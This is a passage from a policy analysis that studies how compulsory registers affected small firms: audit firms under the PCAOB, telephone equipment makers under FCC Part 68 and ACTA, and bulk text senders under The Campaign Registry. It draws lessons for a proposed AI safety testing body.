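Since then the number of brokerage firms, which have a self-regulatory organization, has fallen, while the number of adviser firms, which have none, has risen. This is only suggestive, because customers were also moving from commissions to annual fees, which would have favored advisers under any regulator. But a founder who finds FINRA too slow or too expensive can get an adviser's license instead, if the founder can do without commissions on trades. The 2012 bill would have put advisers under a self-regulatory organization too.

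## Small audit firms after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Every company that sells shares to the American public must have an outside accounting firm audit its accounts, and since October 2003 that firm has had to be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Hundreds of small audit firms stopped auditing public companies at about the time registration opened. The big accounting firms did not run the PCAOB as the dealers had run the NASD, so the case helps to show how compulsory registration affects small firms when established competitors don't control it.

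### From peer review to inspection

For the previous 25 years accountants had policed one another. In 1977, after a series of accounting scandals, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's association, headed off government oversight by setting up a section for firms with listed clients. Williams (2021) recounts in *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation* that members agreed to peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. A board of non-accountants oversaw the scheme, but the AICPA controlled its budget and cut off its funding after a decision the AICPA disliked.

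The AICPA's SEC Practice Section had trouble attracting small firms. In 1980 it had 230 members, while about 600 firms with at least one listed client stayed outside. It lowered its dues, relaxed its insurance requirement and stopped asking for the names of members' clients. Wide membership was its best argument against government regulation. Membership jumped only when the AICPA made joining compulsory for its members who audited listed companies, reaching 1,257 firms by August 1995. An industry body that needs a wide membership to look legitimate has a reason to keep entry easy. SAFA may have the same reason while its standards are voluntary and Congress is considering a regulator.

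The arrangement ended after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The SEC blamed unreliable funding, inconsistent reviews, voluntary membership, weak sanctions and secret proceedings. Congress created the PCAOB, a private nonprofit corporation, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The SEC appoints its five members and must approve its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff preparing in case PCAOB is eliminated*. Accountants hold two of the five seats, and the Act bars them from the other three.

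### What a firm had to do

Under the U.S. Code, an unregistered firm may not prepare or issue an audit report on a listed company. Firms had until October 22, 2003 to register, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing* (2003). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can refuse an application, so registration is in effect a license.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has rarely refused to register a firm. By Williams' count, it had refused 46 applications by 2021, 36 of them because the firm had already done audit work without registering and eight because the firm had failed to pay fees or file reports during an earlier registration. Applicants describe their quality-control policies, disclose lawsuits and disciplinary cases, list their accountants and agree to hand over documents. They don't have to show that they have ever audited a listed company.

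The PCAOB charges small audit firms a small application fee. Its *Application Fees* sets the fee at $500 for a firm with fewer than 50 listed clients, $3,000 for 50 to 100, $29,000 for 101 to 1,000 and $390,000 above that. A firm with 20 listed clients therefore pays $25 per client, while a firm with 1,300 pays $300. FINRA's application fee, by contrast, costs small firms more per broker than large ones. The PCAOB raises most of its money from listed companies in proportion to their market value. In an early round, the 1,000 largest companies owed 87 percent of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*.

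Inspection costs much more. The board's staff choose some of a firm's audits, review the working papers and publish part of what they find. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. Peer reviewers had mostly interviewed staff and read documents about a firm's procedures, without directly testing the audits.

The cost of preparing for inspections is largely fixed. If training, documentation and insurance cost an extra $30,000 a year (an invented figure), a firm whose only listed client paid $40,000 for its audit would lose three-quarters of the fee and might sensibly drop the client.

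### Who left

DeFond and Lennox (2011) found, in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients (companies that file their accounts with the SEC) left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Fargher, Jiang and Yu (2018), who re-examined the result, date the departures to 2002–2004. The old peer-review section had 1,257 members in 1995, some with no listed clients, so 600 departures may have been roughly half of the small firms doing this work. This estimate is rough because the two counts are years apart.

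"Left the market" means that a firm stopped auditing SEC clients, not that it closed. A local accounting firm can go back to working for private companies and charities and preparing tax returns. A startup whose only product is an AI model has no similar work to fall back on, so a rule that an accounting firm could survive might put the startup out of business.

*Local and Regional Audit Firms and the Market for SEC Audits* (2004) draws on interviews with partners at firms that had stopped auditing listed companies. Their main reasons were the stricter oversight they expected from the PCAOB, the rising cost of liability insurance and closer scrutiny of listed companies. Inspections of small firms had barely begun, so many of these partners were reacting to oversight they expected, and the board had neither refused to register their firms nor inspected them.

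### Exclusion or the removal of weak firms

The number of small firms can fall through exclusion or removal. Exclusion happens when the cost of the register or a decision by its operator drives out a firm whose work was good enough for its customers. Removal happens when a firm leaves because scrutiny has exposed its poor work, or soon would. Customers lose from exclusion and may well gain from removal. Counting departures doesn't distinguish the two, so one has to compare the work of the firms that left with that of the firms that stayed, and find out what the departed firms' customers got afterwards.

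DeFond and Lennox compared the small audit firms that left with those that stayed. The firms that left were more likely to have avoided peer review and to have broken the PCAOB's rules, and they had received harsher reports from peer reviewers and inspectors. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely than the old ones had been to issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may not survive the coming year. An auditor who gives that warning risks losing the client, so researchers treat it as a sign of independence. DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections improved auditing by giving low-quality firms a reason to leave.

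Part of this evidence is close to circular, because a firm that dislikes oversight will tend both to skip peer review and to leave when oversight becomes compulsory, however good its audits are. The harsh reports are more direct evidence, but for a firm that left before its first inspection, they could only have come from peer review, the system Congress had just replaced. The additional going-concern warnings weren't necessarily more accurate either, since a new auditor who didn't know the client, working in the nervous years after Enron, might have warned more often regardless of skill.

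Fargher and colleagues asked the same question using the clients' accounts. They looked at whether each client later had to restate its accounts and at its discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and that ordinary business doesn't explain. Unusually large discretionary accruals can be a sign of manipulation. On these measures, they did not find that the small firms that left had done worse work than the small firms that took over their clients.

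If that is right, the new regime drove out many firms that were about as competent as those that stayed, which is much closer to exclusion. But both measures are noisy, and a restatement happens only if somebody discovers the error, so the study could have missed a real difference. The safest reading is that the firms that left had worse records with their overseers, but whether they were worse auditors is still disputed.

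The effects of registration would be harder to judge for AI. Accounting researchers had decades of audit reports and restatements, and they still disagree. If an AI register opened and half the small developers withdrew, there would be no comparable record of their models' safety, so the register's supporters and critics could each interpret the withdrawals as they liked.

### What else changed in 2002

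The Act introduced registration along with many other changes. *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, by Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, compared American companies with foreign ones that the Act didn't cover. The results suggest that in its first year the Act pushed small companies out of the public market but had little effect on larger ones. Small listed companies are the most likely clients for small auditors. If an auditor's only listed client went private, the auditor counted as a departure even if it had been willing to register.

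Section 404 of the Act made companies assess their own financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment. Chhaochharia, Otto and Vig (2011), in *The Unintended Effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, note that many people consider this the Act's most expensive requirement, and that companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares received several exemptions. The requirement reached larger companies only in late 2004, so it can't have directly burdened most of the auditors that had left by then, though their clients may have expected it.

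The rise in insurance premiums probably had more to do with Enron than with the register. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002, and insurers would have noticed that without any new law. The $500 fee is the least plausible reason the firms left. The prospect of inspection is a likely one, since the partners named it. But every auditor of listed companies had to register by the same date, so there is no unregistered group for comparison, and nobody can say how many of the 600 would have stayed if the Act had contained only a register.

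### Fees and the largest firms

The loss of small firms may be one reason audit fees rose after the Act, but auditors also had more work and there weren't enough of them. Andrew Sutherland, an accounting professor quoted by MIT Sloan, says the shortage has since eased but calls it "a cautionary tale for future regulatory changes," because training an auditor takes several years. An AI rule that suddenly required outside safety audits would face the same problem.

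The biggest firms don't seem to have gained much from the departures. *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets*, by Bourveau, Fluharty-Jaidee and colleagues, found that the Big Four's (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) share of all audit fees was very stable from 2003 to 2023, while their presence among companies traded on Nasdaq and over the counter fell substantially. These figures start too late to show any shift in 2002, when Andersen's clients were also looking for new auditors.

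The Big Four still audit 89.5 percent of the largest class of SEC-registered companies, compared with 49.7 percent of SEC-registered companies overall, according to Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?*. Ciconte, a researcher quoted in the article, attributes their dominance among the largest companies to the investment in technology and skills that big clients require. That barrier would exist even without a register.

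Among the smallest firms, publishing inspection results moved clients from one small firm to another. Brian Daugherty of the University of Wisconsin told Compliance Week that firms with a single listed client suffer most from a bad report, and that they typically lose the client to another small firm that has no bad report. Removing poor auditors ought to work this way, but it depends on customers trusting the inspectors, and they would have less reason to trust a bad report written by a competitor's staff.

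*The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* suggests that the lighter inspection schedule for small firms split small and midsize firms into two tiers of quality and fees, and that the firms inspected more often made more rigorous decisions. An exemption from SAFA's tests could similarly mark small developers' models as second-rate.

### New firms kept coming

Whatever drove out the 600 firms, new ones kept entering the market. Kitto, Lamoreaux and Williams, in *The Quality of Audit Firms Entering the Public Company Audit Market*, counted 388 firms that entered between 2004 and 2017 with no previous experience of auditing public companies, or about 28 a year. They charged less and did worse work, with more misstatements in their clients' accounts, more deficiencies found by inspectors and more disciplinary orders. Clients were also more likely to dismiss them later.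 Registration evidently didn't screen out weak firms.

Williams, a former deputy director at the PCAOB, thinks the board should require relevant experience before registering a firm. Her main example is HLB Mann Judd, an Australian firm that registered in February 2015 without having to describe its experience with American listed companies. It audited one such company's accounts for six financial years. Inspectors examined its work in 2018, and in 2020 the board revoked its registration, partly because the firm had never considered whether it was competent to do the job. An experience requirement would have prevented this, but it would also have kept out many of the 388 firms, including some that did good work. New firms would also struggle to gain the required experience, since they can't do the work without being registered.

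Many firms register with no intention of auditing a listed company. In 2019, 1,796 firms were registered, but only 597 of them audited public companies. In the 2004 interviews, partners at firms with no SEC clients said they had registered mainly to signal quality to private companies and nonprofits. The compulsory register therefore gave small firms a credential they could use to attract clients, but it was weak evidence of quality because the board doesn't inspect firms that do no work requiring registration.

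The number of firms registered with the PCAOB is a poor measure of competition. It grew when brokers' auditors had to register and fell sharply after 2010, but Bourveau and colleagues found that most of the firms that withdrew had done almost no public-company work. The PCAOB (2024) also adopted a rule that lets it remove firms that neither file reports nor pay fees for two consecutive years.

### When the customers are small

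The register also raises costs for businesses that must hire auditors from it. Since 2010, even privately owned stockbrokers have needed a PCAOB-registered auditor, a requirement introduced in response to Bernard Madoff's fraud. Roll Call's *Arkansas duo goes to bat for small investment brokers* (2026) cites a four-person brokerage in Little Rock that reported compliance costs of about $40,000 a year. In 2018, about 300 small brokers complained that a three-person business was "held to the same standards as Merrill Lynch."

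In September 2026 Representative French Hill introduced a bill to free brokers with fewer than 150 employees from the requirement if they don't hold clients' assets. Senator Tom Cotton was preparing a companion bill. Opponents of the 2018 version said it would cover about 80 percent of firms and would "exempt some of the worst-performing auditors" from federal scrutiny. Both complaints can be true, because tiny brokers can afford only the cheapest auditors, and the evidence on new entrants suggests that cheap audits are often worse.

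### The board's own future

The first Trump administration proposed folding the PCAOB into the SEC in 2020, and Republicans in Congress tried again in 2025. The House passed a budget bill containing the merger by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. On June 19 the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision would need 60 votes. Flook (2025), in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*, thought it almost certainly could not get them. Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger?* also lists the practical objections that inspectors would probably not move to the SEC for lower government pay, and that the 2022 agreement that opened Chinese audit firms to inspection covers the PCAOB's employees, not the government's.

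The board survived, and early in 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at EY, as its chair. In June the board proposed dropping some quality-control rules from 2024, including one that would have required the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Small firms didn't face that requirement, so dropping it would help only their biggest competitors.

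Inspectors have also suddenly found far fewer faults at the Big Four. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that such a drop would happen by chance, and considers whether the audits improved or the inspections changed. If inspections have become gentler only for the largest firms, a board could end up favoring incumbents even though no incumbent runs it. The evidence from 2002–2004 is unaffected because it predates these changes.

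In November the board approved a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, and the board has a one-year budget of $350 million, according to Going Concern's *Audit Quality*. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board has also divided its enforcement staff into five units, one for the global networks and another for firms outside them. It is too early to tell whether small firms will face more enforcement now that they have a unit to themselves.

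## Telephone equipment: from AT&T's connecting devices to an industry registry

Before 1968, an American who attached an outside company's device to AT&T's telephone network risked losing the line. A federal agency later kept a register of telephone equipment, which an industry body now runs. A manufacturer can start selling a new telephone after testing it, signing a declaration that it meets the standard and listing it in the register.

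### The ban and the Carterfone

AT&T provided telephone service in most of the country, and its subsidiary Western Electric made almost all the telephones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, writes in *Part 68* (2026) that this arrangement kept harmful equipment off the network but also created a monopoly in making telephone equipment. AT&T's tariff, the published terms of its service, forbade customers to attach anything the telephone company hadn't supplied. If they did, the company could disconnect the device or end their service.

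The first successful challenge concerned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fastened to a telephone's mouthpiece. In 1956 a federal appeals court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental." The FCC then told AT&T to stop barring harmless devices. But AT&T's revised tariff, filed in 1957, still barred devices that linked the network to another system, even harmless ones.

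Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, began selling such a device in 1959. His Carterfone let someone using a two-way radio, for example on an oil rig, talk to someone on the telephone. An operator put the telephone's handset in a cradle, and the Carterfone switched the radio to sending when the caller spoke and back to receiving when the caller stopped. AT&T threatened to suspend service on lines that used it, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*. Carter had still sold about 3,500 Carterfones to dealers and distributors by the end of 1966.

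He also sued AT&T under the antitrust laws, and the court asked the FCC to decide whether the tariff was reasonable. AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over the equipment because it was responsible for the whole system, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC found that the Carterfone didn't harm the network and that nobody had shown a substantial risk from allowing other harmless devices. It said AT&T could go on improving the network, and outside manufacturers would have to keep up.

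The examiner who heard the case wanted to lift the ban only for the Carterfone. The commissioners struck down the whole rule, because otherwise the makers of other devices would have had to challenge it again. Their ruling came nine years after Carter's first sale. They still allowed AT&T to block devices that actually caused harm and to set reasonable technical standards, and AT&T interpreted that permission broadly.

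### The connecting device

AT&T filed new tariffs in November 1968, and they took effect in January. Customers could now attach other companies' equipment, but only through a "protective connecting arrangement" that AT&T supplied. Bernard Strassburg, who headed the FCC's telephone bureau, later testified that "AT&T went well beyond the requirements of Carterfone," as History of Computer Communications recounts. Opponents complained that the tariffs banned every customer-owned unit for sending control signals to the network, whether or not it was harmful, the kind of assumption the Carterfone decision had rejected. The FCC dismissed their requests to suspend the tariffs but left them free to try again.

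The connecting device requirement raised rivals' costs but did not apply to AT&T's own telephones. The court in *North Carolina Utilities Commission* noted that telephone companies bought a substantial part of their own equipment from independent manufacturers. The same telephone could therefore need a connecting device if a customer bought it but not if the telephone company did. Even if AT&T checked the equipment it bought, it could have published its criteria and let other manufacturers meet them.

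If AT&T had charged $2 a month for the device (an invented figure), a customer would have paid $120 over five years, more than twice the price of a $50 telephone. A customer who rented from AT&T would have paid nothing extra. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the rule added nothing to the incumbent's average cost, so any increase in the price of telephones was pure gain for AT&T. According to History of Computer Communications, other companies soon sold their own versions of the device, one of which was originally an AT&T design, and claimed that these were cheaper and better. The companies had an interest in saying so, but a supplier with no competition has little reason to keep its price down or deliver quickly, and a customer who had bought a rival's telephone couldn't use it until the device arrived.

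The requirement did not stop all entry. It also applied to modems, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines. History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969* describes dozens of startups that saw the new tariffs as an opportunity, although they needed years to win unobstructed competition. By July 1978 customers were using 160,000 of the connecting devices, but that figure does not include people who decided that a rival's telephone wasn't worth the trouble.

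AT&T was partly right about the danger. An expert panel told the FCC that uncontrolled connection would harm the network and that AT&T's technical limits were sound (National Academies Press, 1970). The panel also found that engineers could specify the harms, and the protections against them, clearly enough for people with normal technical skills to follow. This weakened the case for AT&T's connecting device, because manufacturers could use the criteria to build the protection into their own products.

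A 1974 dispute showed how hard it was for either side to judge a device without agreed criteria. Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine powered by four batteries, and AT&T insisted on a connecting device. The FCC assumed in its arguments that four batteries couldn't harm a telephone network, but Phonemate had designed the machine badly, and it could do harm in some circumstances. By the time this emerged, AT&T had come to see its own position as absurd and Phonemate didn't want its mistake known, so they settled. AT&T supplied protective circuitry, which Phonemate put inside every machine (History of Computer Communications).

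### Registration by the government

In the mid-1970s the FCC replaced the connecting device with a register, under rules known as Part 68. Telephone companies had to connect any manufacturer's equipment that met the published technical criteria. A manufacturer tested its product, applied to the FCC and waited for approval before selling it. Customers could not lawfully connect unapproved equipment directly to the network, so registration worked as a license, but the agency granting it did not sell telephones.

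The grounds for refusal were also narrow. Officials could reject a newcomer's product only for one of four harms: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, faults in their billing machines, or worse service for other customers. A telephone that sounded terrible to its owner, or even to the person at the other end of the call, did not count as harmful.

State regulators, led by North Carolina's utilities commission, fought the FCC in court. Most telephones carry both local calls, which the states regulated, and long-distance calls, so a state could undo the federal permission by banning a customer's telephone from the local network. The federal appeals court in Richmond ruled for the FCC on this question in 1976 and upheld the register itself in 1977. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case. The entrants had to wait for two more lawsuits to end, this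 time with the FCC on their side.

The FCC says the rules created a vibrant, competitive market with lower prices and many new kinds of equipment, but it is judging its own rules and gives no figures for prices or AT&T's share of sales. The best available figure is the number of products on record with the FCC, which was some 30,000 by January 2001 according to *Overview & Analysis of FCC Part 68 Streamlining Order* (Roleson, 2001), a summary that a Hewlett-Packard engineer wrote for an industry committee. That is more than 1,000 a year since the mid-1970s, in a market that one manufacturer previously had almost to itself. The count doesn't show how many companies made the products, and other changes helped, including the breakup of AT&T in 1984 and cheaper electronics. Still, it is hard to see how so many products could have reached customers if each had needed a part from AT&T.

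### Handing the register to the industry

In 1996, Congress told the FCC to review its rules every two years and drop those it no longer needed. In 2000, the FCC considered relying on one private gatekeeper, relying on several standards bodies, or adopting industry standards by reference (*2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules*, 2000). It chose a single gatekeeper, the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments (ACTA). "Terminal" means the equipment at the customer's end of the line.

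According to Roleson, the FCC reasoned that manufacturers, laboratories and telephone companies had the expertise, that a responsible manufacturer gains nothing by selling equipment that damages the network, and that the industry would adapt the criteria to new technology faster than a federal agency. The FCC also expected manufacturers to save millions of dollars a year.

Two trade associations, the Telecommunications Industry Association and the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions, sponsor ACTA. Any company or group with an interest in its work can join, and each member chooses one of four segments: telephone and data service providers, equipment manufacturers, testing laboratories, and everyone else, which can include consumer groups and law firms. Service providers want a safe network, manufacturers want to sell telephones, and laboratories earn money from tests. The FCC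 wanted no segment to dominate and wanted small businesses to be able to take part.

The FCC also limited what ACTA could do, in *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001):

- ACTA publishes technical criteria but doesn't write them. Standards bodies accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) do that, through procedures that must be as open as the FCC's own rulemaking.
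- The criteria may address only the four harms to the network.
- ACTA must keep the register in a way that gives no company or part of the industry a competitive advantage.
- ACTA must give 30 days' public notice of any proposed criteria. An objector can go through the standards body's appeals, and then to the FCC, or straight to the FCC within the 30 days.

The FCC reviews these objections *de novo*, meaning that it decides the question afresh. The SEC, by contrast, had generally deferred to the NASD.

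The FCC also stopped requiring every manufacturer to get outside approval. A manufacturer can still pay a private certification body to check its test results, or it can issue a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, a signed statement that identifies the product and the responsible company and lists the standards the product meets. The manufacturer sends a copy to ACTA, posts another on its website and includes one with every telephone. It must keep the test records for at least ten years after it stops making the product. Roleson explains that the manufacturer can start selling as soon as it has filed the declaration, and that its laboratory needs no accreditation.

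The FCC can revoke approval if a product harms the network or the manufacturer lied, and the product then can't return for six months. Some companies asked the FCC to reconsider self-declaration. The FCC refused (FCC, 2002) and also dropped a rule that the responsible company be located in the United States, requiring only an agent there to receive legal papers. According to the published summary of the order (2002), there had been few documented problems with testing by unaccredited laboratories.

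### What a listing costs

ACTA charges everyone the same fees. Its *Submission Guidelines* (2025) set a fee of $995 for a company code, which a manufacturer needs once, and $995 for each new product. The table adds the FCC's 2026 estimates of laboratory and staff costs to show what a newcomer would pay to list its first telephone.

| | Self-declaration | Outside certification |
|---|---|---|
| Company code | $995 | $995 |
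| Listing | $995 | $995 |
| Laboratory tests | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Staff time | $144 | $1,416 |
| Total | $3,634 | $4,906 |

The laboratory figure is an average, and the FCC says actual costs range from a few hundred dollars to several thousand. The certification total excludes any separate fee the certifier charges. After that, the company pays $150 a year to confirm its contact details, or $115 if it does so early.

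A flat fee is harder on small firms. The total cost of self-declaration adds $3.63 to each telephone if the newcomer sells 1,000 and less than four cents if it sells 100,000. But the amounts are so small that the difference matters only to a business that could hardly have survived anyway. The annual charge also rose from $125 to $150 in October 2025, according to ACTA's *Public Notices*, and the 2001 rules set no limit on what ACTA can charge to file.

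Outside certification costs about $1,300 more by these estimates, yet 60 percent of the listings use it. Roleson reports that the FCC expected some small manufacturers to see a certificate as a competitive advantage.

### Signs of exclusion

ACTA has run the register since 2001 and was taking filings for 2027 in early December 2026. The evidence here is thin.

There is no known case of ACTA refusing or delaying a manufacturer's registration to protect a competitor, but few people have looked for one.

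The FCC counts 68 to 81 companies filing each year, with about 268 listings among them. It also cites census data showing 161 American makers of telephone equipment in 2023 and says the large majority are small, though it counts companies with up to 1,000 employees as small. When the FCC asked for public comment on the rules in December 2025, it received none. The same document mentions an absence of past complaints, but only about the hearing aid rules, so this doesn't show whether manufacturers are content with ACTA.

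The number of listings is far below the average under the FCC's register. That isn't necessarily a sign of exclusion, because Americans have been giving up landlines for mobile phones, which ACTA's register doesn't cover, and about 45 million wired lines remain. The shrinking market also makes the quiet record less impressive, because an incumbent has little reason to try to control registration in a declining business.

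Newcomers with unusual products have the strongest reason to worry. The FCC no longer grants waivers for equipment that doesn't fit the criteria, so a newcomer must persuade an accredited standards body to change the criteria or write new ones, and can't sell the product for direct connection in the meantime. The body is supposed to consider only technical merit, but established manufacturers and telephone companies are likely to supply much of its expertise. The newcomer can challenge published criteria before the FCC, but that right is of limited use if no criteria exist for its product.

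### Why the register stayed open

ACTA's first set of criteria was expected to copy the FCC's rules word for word, so ACTA's members could not start with a standard designed around their own products. ACTA's *Documents* dates the main technical standard to 2009 and its latest addendum to July 2016. A small manufacturer can buy the standard, design to it and be fairly confident that it will still apply when the product is ready.

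The market was also open before the industry took over registration. Thousands of products were already on sale, customers were used to buying telephones in shops, and telephone companies were legally required to connect anything that complied. Bringing back something like the connecting device would have hurt many established manufacturers as well as newcomers, whereas in 1968 the only large manufacturer was the company that wrote the connecting-device rule.

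Self-declaration probably did the most to protect small firms, because it gives competitors no chance to reject a product. ACTA can delete a filing with uncorrected errors, but it doesn't judge the product. But self-declaration works only because the criteria are settled. If a manufacturer declares that a telephone meets a published voltage limit, another laboratory can check.

The FCC still hears objections to criteria, punishes false declarations and decides which equipment the rules cover. ATIS, one of ACTA's sponsors, records that ACTA's representatives once asked the FCC which products had to register. In 2017 the FCC used its power over coverage to add internet telephones to the register for the purposes of its hearing-aid rules. An industry body that could decide for itself which products to cover might have made the same decision with its members' sales in mind.

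### Where AI testing differs

Startups and open-weight developers already sell or give away AI models without anyone's permission. A body such as SAFA would therefore be imposing a new requirement, and customers would notice if their suppliers disappeared. This gives smaller developers some protection, though it would weaken if large buyers began to insist on certificates.

AI models have no settled criteria like those for telephone equipment. The telephone standard needed three addenda in the seven years to 2016 and has none listed since. At the rate of progress that McKernon and colleagues cite, the computing needed to reach a given AI ability would fall by a factor of about 600 to 1,500 over seven years. The tests would also have to keep changing, and a small developer that had prepared for one version would soon have to prepare for the next.

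AI tests are also harder to reproduce than telephone tests. Two laboratories can measure the voltage a telephone puts on the line and get the same answer. The result of testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon depends partly on how skilfully the tester questions it, so a model that passes in one laboratory may fail in another. This makes self-declaration less trustworthy for AI models, and a regulator would have good reason to want outside testers. But outside testing brings back the possibility of delay or refusal, which self-declaration had removed for telephones.

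SAFA as reported also has no equivalent of the FCC. A federal agency could fill that role without taking over the testing, by hearing objections to SAFA's standards afresh and deciding which developers they cover. That would help a startup that objected to an existing test, but it would do less for one whose model had abilities that no test yet covered. Products that no test covers are now rare in the telephone market, where their makers have to wait for a committee, but such models are close to the norm among AI developers trying to reach the frontier.

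## Text-message senders and voice carriers in the United States

Since 2021, American businesses that send text messages in bulk from ordinary telephone numbers have had to register with a private company called The Campaign Registry. This registry is the closest working parallel to the AI body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Private companies set it up, other private companies enforce it by charging unregistered customers extra or turning them away, and no regulator seems to supervise it. An industry board also decides which telephone carriers may digitally sign calls, but Congress and the FCC back that register, and there is much better evidence of how small firms have fared under it.

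### How a business gets on the register

Businesses had begun texting from ten-digit numbers, which the industry calls 10DLC (ten-digit long code), and some sent spam. The mobile carriers wanted to know who was texting their customers. *The Campaign Registry*, from T-Mobile's parent company, Deutsche Telekom, explains that the carriers joined with the messaging firm Kaleyra to create a single record of who sent each message and what the sender claimed to be sending.

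A business normally registers through a messaging company, known as a campaign service provider. The Campaign Registry's *About Us* and its price list describe these steps:

1. The messaging company opens an account with the registry, which costs $200 once, and registers its customer as a "brand." The registry checks the customer's identity.
2. An outside firm can vet the brand and give it a score from 0 to 100.
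3. The messaging company registers each campaign, stating who is sending the messages and what they are about.
4. After approval, the texts go out through an aggregator, a firm with a direct connection to the carriers' networks.

The score mainly affects speed. AWS's *10DLC registration process*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, says a higher score can raise the sending rate but doesn't guarantee it, and that a score doesn't apply to campaigns the business has already created. A newcomer who registers a campaign before getting vetted may therefore pay for a score that doesn't speed up that campaign. The messaging company Twilio used to limit each account to one picture message a second. According to Twilio's *Increased MMS rate limits for A2P 10DLC Phone Numbers in the U.S* (2026), a customer with a score of 75 or more can now send up to 40 a second to each major carrier. Sending 30,000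 picture messages to one carrier's subscribers would take more than eight hours at the old rate and less than 13 minutes at the new maximum.

The registry itself does not block messages. The telecoms analyst Alan Quayle, a persistent critic, describes registered status as a flag that lets a message pass. Other companies penalize senders who lack it. AT&T charges 0.35 cents for an outgoing text from a registered sender and 1 cent for one from an unregistered sender, according to Bandwidth, a company that connects businesses to the carriers. T-Mobile charges 0.45 and 1.2 cents, and Verizon 0.45 and 1 cent. Messaging companies add their own conditions; for example, Convey's *A2P Fees Surcharges* says customers must attach their ten-digit numbers to a registered campaign to keep using the approved route. Registration has become close to a license because the companies that senders depend on insist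 on it.

### The registry's owner also sells messaging

In 2023 Tata Communications, an Indian telecoms group, offered about $100 million for Kaleyra, the registry's sole owner. Some American communications professionals argued that a foreign owner could interfere with candidates' texts in the 2024 election, Commsrisk reported. Tata Communications completed the purchase in October 2023. In January 2026 it disclosed the dissolution of a subsidiary named Campaign Registry, Inc. (Tata Communications' *Intimation under Regulation 30 of SEBI* (2026)), but the registry reissued its price list four days later, so the service evidently continued. Tata's latest annual results show revenue of 8.4 billion rupees, or roughly $90 million, for its campaign registry business, though some of that presumably goes to the vetting firms.

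The money comes from senders, through their messaging companies. Those companies have another reason to be uneasy, because Tata competes with them. Quayle's *Tata Communications / Kaleyra are at it again, using the TCR mailing list* reproduces a sales email in which an employee told a messaging company that it would be "lot cheaper working with us" and mentioned that the group also owned the registry. Quayle says Tata found the recipient through the registry's mailing list. That accusation comes from a critic and an annoyed customer, and the email shows only that the salesperson thought owning the registry was a selling point. Still, a messaging company has to give the registry its customers' names and describe their campaigns, and a rival with access to those entries could use them to approach its customers.

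### What it costs a small sender

Cardoso's *TCR Fees and Pricing* (2025) lists the registry's charges, last updated in January 2026. Bandwidth's *Costs associated with 10DLC* adds a $15 fee for each campaign review and a three-month minimum commitment. The table applies these charges to the first year of two hypothetical businesses, one sending 500 texts a month and the other 100,000, divided equally among the three big carriers. The smaller business appears twice, with and without the low-volume rate, because it might not get that rate. The figures exclude the messaging company's own prices.

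| | Small sender, low-volume rate | Small sender, standard rate | Large sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the year | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Brand registration | $4.50 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Brand vetting | none | $41.50 | $41.50 |
| Campaign review | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Monthly fees | $18 | $120 | $120 |
| Carrier surcharges | $25 | $25 | $5,000 |
| Total | $62.50 | $206 | $5,181 |
| Cost per text | 1.04 cents | 3.43 cents | 0.43 cents |

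The small sender pays almost eight times as much per text as the large one at the standard rate and about two and a half times as much at the low-volume rate. But $62.50 a year is unlikely to stop a business that has any use for texting. A fine would be a heavier burden, since the lowest on Bandwidth's list, $500 for a serious violation of the messaging rules, is eight times the small sender's entire annual bill.

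If the small sender didn't register and its texts still got through, it would pay $64 in surcharges, only $1.50 more than it pays as a registered sender. If it sent slightly fewer texts, staying unregistered would be cheaper in the first year. The surcharge therefore gives very small senders little reason to register. Their main reason is the risk that a messaging company or carrier will refuse their texts.

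The carriers' surcharges have also risen. T-Mobile raised its fee for a registered text from 0.30 to 0.45 cents in January 2026, according to Twilio's *T-Mobile Messaging Carrier Fee Changes January 2026*. The increase adds $600 to the large sender's annual bill and $3 to the small one's.

### Special rates and who can get them

The registry charges $1.50 a month for a low-volume campaign, $2 for a sole proprietor, $3 for a charity and $10 for most others. The charity rate is twice the low-volume rate, so it helps only charities that text too much to qualify for the low-volume rate. Vonage, another messaging company, requires brands to pass outside vetting before they can create a campaign, but exempts low-volume and sole-proprietor campaigns.

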